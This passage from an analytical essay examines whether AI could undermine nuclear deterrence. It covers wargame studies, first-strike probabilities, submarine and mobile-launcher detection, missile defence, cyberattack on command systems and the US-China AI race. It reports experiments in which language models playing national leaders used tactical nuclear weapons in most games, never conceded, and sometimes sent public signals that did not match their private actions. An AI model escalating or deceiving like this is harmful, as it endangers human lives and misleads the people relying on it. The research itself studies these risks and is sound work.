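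The researchers then showed participants the two options side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, but combined support for the two nuclear options rose to 40 per cent, probably because 100,000 deaths now looked moderate. All the casualty figures were accurate within the story, and Slovic and Lin conclude that better data alone cannot ensure that leaders give suffering its proper weight. The respondents were ordinary citizens with no responsibility for the outcome, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a president would do. But the change between the two rounds is relevant to any AI system that draws up a menu of options, because adding a terrible option can make a bad one more attractive.

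### Language models as leaders in a crisis

Researchers have also had language models make the decisions themselves. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts.

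Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale up to 1,000 that the models could not see.

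At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident built into the game escalated an already extreme move. The models never chose any of the eight options for giving something up, even when losing.

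GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and never won, but in games with one it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Its opponents' forecasts often failed when it switched from restraint to escalation. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would go no further than a large conventional attack. On the next turn GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Claude made a similar mistake when it was well ahead one turn before a deadline and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve.

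These failures matter more than the amount of nuclear use for judging whether AI will let a state anticipate its rival. The models forecast well while the opponent kept to its habits. In the games without deadlines, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of only 85 points on the scale. But a government most needs a forecast when its rival is about to do something new, and past behaviour is then a poor guide. A rival that knows it is being watched can also deliberately set a pattern and then break it.

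The experiment has several limits. Each model filled only 14 of the 42 leaders' seats, so a few games can change the percentages a lot. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, which makes their effect hard to separate from that of the rest of the story. The instructions described one of the leaders as tolerant of risk, and every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to play for victory. No humans played for comparison. The models also had time to think despite the deadlines, since they wrote a full assessment every turn. Their situation was closer to that of a government that expects to lose soon than to that of a president with six minutes to decide.

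### How better prediction could prevent wars

War does some harm to both sides, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rivals may miss this deal because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and reason to exaggerate both. If AI gave governments a more accurate idea of each other's strength, it could remove one cause of war.

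Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever wins. The first state thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 80 − 10 = 70 from a war and won't accept less. The second state thinks the first has only a 50 per cent chance. It expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war and will give up at most 60, so no deal is possible. If better forecasts led both to put the first state's chance at 65 per cent, the first would accept anything above 55 and the second would give up as much as 75. With these losses, some deal exists as long as the two estimates are less than 20 percentage points apart.

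This works if both sides' estimates improve, but a better forecast on only one side can have the opposite effect. Suppose both states put the first state's chance of winning at 50 per cent, so that it would accept 40 and could get up to 60. It then uses AI to find a flaw in the other's air defences that raises its real chance to 80 per cent. It now wants at least 70, while its rival still offers no more than 60. The first state can't justify the new demand without revealing the flaw, which the rival would then repair. The argument that AI makes stability impossible concerns exactly this case, in which one power anticipates better than the other.

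The political scientist Sarah Kreps is more hopeful. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Kreps argues that the danger is greatest before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got, so they assume the worst. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If Kreps is right, getting through the period quickly might be safer than dragging it out.

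AGI could help leaders see how a crisis might develop. For example, it could estimate how a blockade would affect politics inside the other country, or how a rival might interpret a military exercise. Kreps doesn't expect governments to share one system, but they could agree on common ways of testing their own systems, stating assumptions and presenting results. They might then roughly agree on what a particular move would lead to, even if they disagreed about each other's intentions.

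The proposal depends on rivals being able to observe each other's progress, for instance by tracking computing power or energy use. Kreps assumes a moderate level of openness but admits that it may be hard to achieve, since a state that reveals its progress could fall behind one that doesn't. The historical comparison is only partly encouraging. By 1983, two decades after the period Kreps describes, the superpowers knew far more about each other's arsenals, but Petrov's false alarm still happened. In Payne's games, conflicts escalated faster when both sides found each other highly credible, so clear signals do not always calm a crisis.

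Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, because companies in a hurry neglect safety. AI companies used to hold back some new models for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. Brundage and Kreps also disagree about how long the ambiguous period will last. Kreps put AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the period will be short, as Kreps would like, but governments will have very little time to build the openness that is supposed to make it safe.

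Lonergan and Horowitz both doubt that AI will only strengthen or only weaken deterrence. Lonergan expects better information about a rival's abilities and intentions to help deterrence if the algorithms are reliable and their data are not badly biased. The current evidence on both conditions is mixed at best. Horowitz thinks it is too early to settle the question empirically, and points out that armed forces have strong reasons to keep control of their nuclear weapons and to avoid systems that fail.

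How much risk a government accepts may depend mainly on how safe it believes its nuclear forces are. Horowitz expects states that are confident they can retaliate to be cautious with AI, because they gain little from reacting faster. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using it in core nuclear functions. Russia, which relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear systems, and North Korea or Pakistan might be even more tempted to automate. If insecurity does encourage automation, a powerful state that uses AI to threaten a rival's nuclear forces could push that rival to automate its response, and so make itself less safe.

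## Could an AI lead disarm a nuclear rival?

A lead in AI would free a state from nuclear deterrence only if the state could attack a nuclear rival without suffering unacceptable damage in return. It would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons, shoot down those that survived, or keep the order to retaliate from getting through. Strategists call attacks on weapons and command systems counterforce. AI could help with each of these tasks, and some writers think a large enough lead might make them work in combination. But an attacker would need to be almost certain of success before trying, which is hard to achieve.

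### How complete a first strike has to be

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, three weapons survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
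| 90% | 30 | practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.965% | 0.1 | 90% |

For a 90 per cent chance of destroying everything, the attacker can therefore afford only about one failure in 2,850 attempts.

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker must destroy a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. The political scientist Sam Winter-Levy explained the dispute in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Most academic specialists think that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would do intolerable damage. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, a view called damage limitation.

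At 99 per cent per weapon, the attacker has about a 92 per cent chance of leaving five survivors or fewer. A government willing to risk five nuclear explosions at home would much prefer those odds to the 5 per cent chance of leaving none. Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, estimates that society-destroying damage would take tens or low hundreds of weapons, so five might not be enough. Five destroyed cities would still be a very heavy loss in a war the attacker had chosen to start.

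### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of a rival's nuclear arsenal to eliminate, and one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for them. This is difficult because modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other, and the sea is getting noisier as shipping grows.

AI could help find submarines by combining signals that are too faint to mean much alone. Winter-Levy mentions sonar, sensors that pick up the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and radar satellites that look for slight wakes on the surface. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, writing in AI Frontiers in June 2026, adds satellites carrying lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light. Some lidar frequencies could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface,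 though only in clear weather. Satellites would give only glimpses, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine once it was found.

Current drones can't stay out for long, and they struggle to communicate over a distance without giving themselves away. Covering the whole ocean would also require putting sensors in waters where the other side could sabotage them. The defender can jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home and protect them there. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, a navy could even move them inland. James Fearon, in a 2025 chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, passes on the suggestion that Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai would be out of reach of anti-submarine forces.

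The Cold War partly supports both sides of this argument. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. A technological lead at sea can therefore last for years, but Winter-Levy doubts that this one ever came close to letting the United States disarm the Soviet Union.

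### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines, because American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more images than analysts can study, and anyone can photograph the launchers that China parades through Beijing. An attacker would probably bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so if AI narrowed that area, the attacker would also need fewer warheads.

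In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) thinks AI, combined with drones, hacked phones and sensors in space, has already made mobile targets trackable. Bracken compares this with the phone apps that American car insurers use to tell, from how someone accelerates and turns, whether a parent or a teenager is driving. The comparison is useful, but it makes the attacker's task look too easy, because the insurers' customers have agreed to be tracked and are not trying to fool the app.

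Even a very accurate system would produce many false targets. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) calculate in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that an algorithm could generate about 100 false targets for every real one if it mistook only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers. Those figures imply about a million other vehicles per launcher. To get down to one false target per launcher, the attacker would have to cut the error rate a hundredfold, or check each candidate with another sensor while the real launchers kept moving.

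The attacker may also misjudge how good its system is. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program trained on views of a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it a near-vertical view of several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. Image recognition has improved a great deal since the test was reported in 2021, but it is still difficult to test a system against conditions that an enemy has chosen.

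A defender can also design images to confuse the software. It can train a substitute model to do the same job, find images that fool the substitute, and try them on the real system, because images that fool one model often fool another. In 2020, researchers defeated 13 proposed protections against this kind of attack. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that neither the deceiver nor the detector can be sure of winning.

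A country can also use cruder measures, such as building dummy launchers, putting netting over roads, making its trucks drive faster, or choosing their routes at random. Fearon points out that no realistic AI could predict a coin toss that a general makes in private. A satellite might still see the truck once it moved, so the defender also needs concealment. If each of 100 launchers had its own ten shelters, and the attacker couldn't see which one it was in, the attacker would have to strike 1,000 shelters to be sure of hitting them all.

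### Shooting down what survives

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. In a longer essay, Pimpale says it makes "the whole scheme viable". If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 weapons, and its defences stopped 96.5 per cent of those that survived, it would have a 90 per cent chance that none landed.

According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. Four fired at the same missile would all miss only about 4 per cent of the time, so on paper the existing system could deal with three surviving missiles quite well. But if each of those missiles released ten convincing decoys, the 44 interceptors would face 33 objects, and on average about one real warhead would get through. If 30 missiles survived and released no decoys, about ten would get through. These estimates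 assume that the interceptors fail independently, which is optimistic if the same decoy fools all of them.

A missile defence has to track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them before they arrive. AI might help it tell warheads from decoys, but only if the AI's training data are good, and a rival can stage missile tests to mislead anyone watching. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors.

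Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme, is meant to do far more than the present system. Pimpale links it to the idea of keeping tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and the longer essay imagines about 100,000. So many are needed because satellites keep moving, and most are out of range of any particular launch. In November 2025, Winter-Levy put the cost of a missile defence system under discussion in Washington at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and thought it might stop North Korea's missiles but definitely not Russia's.

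Pimpale argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. The evidence comes partly from the accounts of two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales about 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of this work for nothing, total costs would fall by roughly half to two thirds. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from production. Pimpale reasonably replies that much of the price of bought-in parts is also engineering work. For example, a device that detects which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000, while its components may cost only a few thousand. Even so, a tenfold saving depends on automating a large part of the supply chain, including a good deal of testing.

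Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean and approach a port. Fearon thinks a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Hidden bombs might preserve deterrence, but they would be frightening because a government could easily lose control of one or have to explain one that the other side had found.

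### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker might also first target the systems that leaders use to detect an attack and order a response, rather than the weapons themselves. The United States has more than 150 such systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command posts. Some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground that could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, and AI does not change that.

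Cyberattack is more promising. Fetter and Sankaran recount that in the 1990s the US Department of Defense discovered an electronic back door through which an intruder could have sent launch orders to its missile submarines. The department has since found serious vulnerabilities in several newer weapons, including the Columbia-class submarine and the Sentinel missile. AI can now find such flaws much faster. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over a warning system outright, but thinks AI could find flaws that would let the attacker confuse or delay one.

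Defenders can use AI to look for the same flaws. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is working on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, although nuclear uses have lower priority than planning and intelligence analysis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) is more alarming and describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command. Both accounts can be true if the work is moving quickly but remains a small part of what armed forces do with AI.

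Governments can also isolate their nuclear networks from the internet and authenticate orders with random codes printed on paper. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after judging that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Cutting communications with London would therefore not necessarily prevent one from firing. The effects of a cyberattack on communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to find and destroy the weapons before communications were restored.

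Cyberattacks undermine the assumption that each weapon survives or fails independently. Suppose all 300 weapons rely on the same software, and the attacker has a 20 per cent chance of disabling them all with one piece of malware. If the malware fails, the attacker still has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon. The chance that no weapon survives rises from 5 per cent to about 24 per cent.

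Shared flaws make complete success more likely even if the average number of surviving weapons stays the same. In the extreme case, all 300 weapons fail or survive together, so the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all and a 1 per cent chance of facing the full arsenal. The average is still three survivors, but if the weapons failed independently, the chance of ten or more surviving would be only about one in a thousand. A shared flaw in the attacker's targeting software would have the same effect, since one type of decoy might fool it everywhere.

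A defender therefore has good reason to keep its weapons as different as possible. Submarines, silos, trucks and bombers that run on separate software and take orders through separate channels are unlikely to share a fatal flaw. A country with one kind of weapon and one network is in more danger than one would expect from its number of warheads.

### Why Fearon expects mutual vulnerability to last

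Fearon argues that AGI could undo the nuclear revolution only by providing a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and that it will probably provide neither. Fearon intends the argument to cover superintelligence too. The most persuasive point is that an attacker can't rehearse a disarming strike. It can test a missile or a sensor, but it can't test thousands of them together against the real enemy, who would mistake the rehearsal for an attack.

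If the operation had 1,000 steps that all had to work, and each was 99.99 per cent reliable, it would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. But the attacker would have to know those reliabilities in advance. It could ask an AI to simulate the strike, but the simulation would depend on guesses about systems that the rival had kept secret. If the attacker believed it had a 99.97 per cent chance of disabling each of 300 weapons, but the true figure was 99 per cent, it would expect about a 90 per cent chance of disabling them all when the real chance was 5 per cent. It could also test its malware on the real network, but that might reveal the malware or look like the start of a war.

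Some of this rests on Fearon being unable to see how an AI could disarm a rival, which is weaker evidence when the AI is assumed to be far cleverer than any human. Edward Geist, a scholar at the research organisation RAND, goes further and argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure about going that far. Fearon also admits to having no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though in that case there might be bigger problems than nuclear war.

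If the weapons survive, a lead in AI is much less useful than it seems. Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and one between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, as Winter-Levy notes, yet they have had little success forcing its government to do anything it strongly opposes. A much richer, AI-driven America would probably have the same difficulty.

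Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups. AGI could help them make biological or chemical weapons, and perhaps eventually radiological or nuclear ones. Fear of retaliation restrains governments, but surely wouldn't restrain a few of the world's eight billion people. AI could also help small groups spread distrust through propaganda, making it harder for societies to act together. The United States and China share an interest in preventing all this, but controls would be difficult because the same AI would have so many legitimate uses. Another danger is that either country might not know whether the group behind an attack was working for the other.

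Lalwani and Winter-Levy also expect nuclear deterrence to survive, but they pay more attention to timing. A state is safe if it can adapt faster than its rival can turn AI into a military advantage. If it can't, its forces may be vulnerable for a time. Winter-Levy adds that the state might not notice its rival's progress, because better software for analysing images the rival already collects leaves almost no trace, while a new fleet of satellites is hard to hide.

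Leaders might still refuse to use the advantage. Lalwani asks whether an American president would even believe that an AI knew with 100 per cent certainty where all of China's weapons were, let alone order an attack. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had none, yet Washington did not attack. That is encouraging, but the United States had few bombs at first, and one case is weak evidence of what a future leader would do if they expected to lose the advantage within months.

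### What a large lead might change

Pimpale thinks deterrence has lasted mainly because a disarming strike was too expensive, and that a country with a large lead in AI could afford one by the mid-2030s. Such a country could build the satellites, drones, accurate missiles and interceptors all at once. The longer essay estimates that this would take two to five years from when the lead became large enough.

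The most feasible version is a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison and most missile submarines are in port. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the target's leaders would need 15 minutes or more to assess the warning and order a response. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. Pimpale thinks the attacker's leaders would find such an attack easier to contemplate. The country with the AI lead might not have to attack, because a rival that believed itself defenceless could give in to a threat.

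There is some precedent for taking this possibility seriously. In 1983, a secret American study found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that arsenals that could survive an attack today may not in future, so nuclear states have good reason to keep competing even when they feel secure.

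But a construction programme of this size would be hard to hide for two to five years. A rival that saw thousands of interceptors going into orbit could keep more submarines at sea and more launchers on the road, neither of which requires advanced AI. Pimpale replies that the leader would improve its methods faster than the rival could respond, but concedes that progress would eventually depend on how quickly people could run physical experiments. The rival's cheapest measures, such as netting and dummy trucks, need very few experiments.

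Specialists who have looked at the components separately are mostly sceptical. Introducing a set of articles on satellites, machine learning, cyberattack, missile defence and quantum technology, Glaser found that together they suggest American prospects of limiting damage are "poor and declining". The articles cover technologies expected over the next decade or two, so they are less informative about what a superintelligence might invent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that a very large AI lead could probably make a disarming strike possible, but that its success would not be certain enough to justify the risk.

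### Why a small chance can still unsettle a rival

An attacker with a 5 per cent chance of complete success would be reckless to try. But the country it might attack doesn't know that the figure is 5 per cent, because it can't inspect the attacker's software or be sure that its own networks are free of flaws. Uncertainty about whether a strike would work therefore deters the attacker but still worries the defender, which wants to be certain that it would fail.

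Building more weapons is an obvious response. If the defender in the first example expanded its arsenal from 300 weapons to 600, the chance that none survived would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) predicts arms races because extra missiles can offset better tracking. Fear of a future capability can be enough to make a state develop new weapons. Fearon thinks Russia developed Poseidon partly because it worried about American missile defences, which even now could not stop a large Russian attack.

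Other precautions carry more immediate risks. Winter-Levy warns that launchers that drive faster will have more accidents, and that a government that fears for its communications may resort to pre-delegation, which authorises officers in advance to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. The agreement still allows pre-delegation, because the officers making the decision are human.

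Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, regardless of what it can actually do. A mistaken belief that AI was about to make a disarming strike possible could increase the pressure to fire first in a crisis, or tempt a government to attack its rival's AI programme before it was too late. The belief alone could also start an arms race through the security dilemma.

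## Would an AI lead across many domains last?

A country that cannot disarm its nuclear rival could still use AI to become richer, better informed and stronger in conventional war. The lead would last if its gains in one area led to gains in the others faster than the rival could copy them. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. American AI companies have sped up, partly because AI now does much of their research, but the best Chinese models are still only months behind.

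### How one gain could lead to another

Suppose a country's AI system finds a cheaper way to make batteries. The country's factories can then build more drones for the same money, and its carmakers can sell more electric cars. Taxes and profits from the cars pay for data centres, which run more AI research. Espionage can also be part of this loop, since a state can use AI to break into a rival's networks and give the stolen designs to its own engineers.

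How far this goes depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in AI raises industrial output by 5 per cent, and the extra output pays for computers that make the AI another 2 per cent better. Each improvement is then a fifth the size of the one before, so they level off at a total of 12.5 per cent. They grow without limit only if each improvement is at least as large as the last, which is the same condition as in Schelling's model of mutual alarm. The real figures would be hard to measure, because a factory or a power station takes years to build.

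According to *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior security officials, the most advanced models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, a lead would be broad, because whoever reaches one threshold first will reach many first.

AI might also free a country from depending on a resource that its rival controls, much as the Haber-Bosch process made Germany's explosives production less dependent on natural saltpetre. Researchers are now using AI to look for alternatives to rare earths, which give China some of its best leverage over the United States. But Pruet and colleagues also consider "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity. If progress is spiky, two rivals could each lead in something the other needs.

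### When AI speeds up AI research

The most direct feedback loop is AI speeding up its own development. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, extensive access so that it could measure this effect inside the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase.

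METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore can't properly check the estimate of acceleration, but the redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks it has methods its competitors lack.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares METR's findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

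That condition is very uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, this work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The second step is the most doubtful, because researchers need computers to test their ideas, and extra ideas are of little use if they all have to wait for the same chips. Davidson thinks that doubling the speed without hitting this limit rules out the strongest versions of the objection. But the limit could still appear later, and Davidson considers runaway growth far from inevitable.

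For now, the United States would benefit whether or not chips limit the loop. If they do, the country with more chips gains most from it. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power used for AI, and China had 15 per cent. If they don't, an early start matters more, and American companies started first.

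### The same delay, a larger gap

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled human would need. They found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

If capability doubles every *T* months, a leader who is *d* months ahead has 2 to the power of *d*/*T* times the follower's level. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a leader six months ahead has 2 to the power of 6/3.6, or about 3.2 times the follower's level. The follower stays at about a third of the leader's level however long the race goes on. A doubling time of one month gives the factor of 64 mentioned earlier.

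| Follower's delay | Leader's multiple if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8 | 64 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 23 | 512 |

If the doubling time fell to one month, a follower would have to cut its delay from six months to about seven weeks to stay within a factor of 3.2 of the leader. A smaller cut would leave it further behind, even though it would be copying faster.

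These forecasts are very sensitive to the doubling rates. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It puts the open models 4.4 months behind on task length and estimates that the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, so on those trends they would catch up in about 11 months. But if the closed models' task length now doubles every 3.6 months, as METR now estimates, the open models are no longer catching up. This comparison is rough because the two estimates may not cover the same tasks.

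The length of the tasks a country's AI can handle also doesn't measure its military power. If one country's AI can handle nine-hour tasks and its rival's can handle 27-hour ones, that doesn't mean the first country has a third as many ships or is a third as likely to win a war. The country with the weaker AI could split a long job into shorter ones and have people check each part. A 64-fold lead in task length might matter a great deal for finding flaws in software and very little for moving fuel to the front.

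Military advantage may also come in jumps. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a trap in a military campaign, a move that looks good until its consequences appear several steps later. If those consequences appear only at the tenth step, a side that improves from planning six steps ahead to planning eight will still fall into the trap. It has to reach ten steps to avoid it.

### How far behind Chinese models are

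*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day for every day that passes without a better release. A single reading therefore depends a lot on who released a model last.

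Comparisons over longer periods show a larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. NIST reported that in the spring of 2026 the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months until July, when the release of Kimi K3 suggested that the gap had shrunk much faster than they expected.

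Hacking matters a great deal to armed forces, and the American lead in AI for hacking had clearly not disappeared in 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The model scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later found that the best open-weight model for cyber work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched what closed models could do six to seven months earlier.

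Some reports express the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent by October. These figures are hard to interpret because a small difference in score can take a long time to make up. On the index that Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, about 8 per cent below the leading American model's 368, yet it was three months behind.

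The gap could also grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. All of these comparisons use models that testers can access. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a government preparing for war would have good reason to keep its best system secret.

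### How a follower catches up

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer still needs chips, but avoids much of the expensive trial and error that went into the stronger model.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, describes more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that show increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling US models, or training new models on their outputs. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason China has been closing the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official has an interest in blaming copying, and the other two have an interest in playing it down. Armed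 forces also benefit from distillation. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

A country can't use distillation to take the lead, because it needs a better model to copy from. The leader can also cut off access by keeping its best model to itself, but it would then lose the sales that help pay for the next one, which would weaken the loop between AI and industry.

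tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and the help that Chinese developers get from American models, as well as distillation. If it is large, Chinese progress would slow down when American progress did, and today's gap would say little about how fast China could advance alone.

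Smuggling, at least, seems to be happening. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Stealing a finished model could erase a six-month delay in a day, though the thief would still need enough chips to run the model widely. Hiring is slower but harder to prevent. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, and that the United States attracts the most talented. Those who go home take their experience with them.

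Open-weight releases spread AI from China to other countries more than from the United States to China. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in early December by Raschka's measure, so China has little to gain from downloading it. Other countries gain far more by downloading China's Kimi. War also spreads know-how. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge, and argue that AI tested in smaller wars is spreading between states.

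AI may also shorten the time that technical secrets last. Pruet and colleagues recall that Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but others worked it out independently years later and published it. If a follower's AI can rediscover the leader's methods in the same way, good security will protect those methods for less time.

It would also be hard to hold China back by crippling one company. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Having so many strong companies makes China better at following than at leading, since many can copy an advance but only one has to make it first.

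### From a better model to a stronger army

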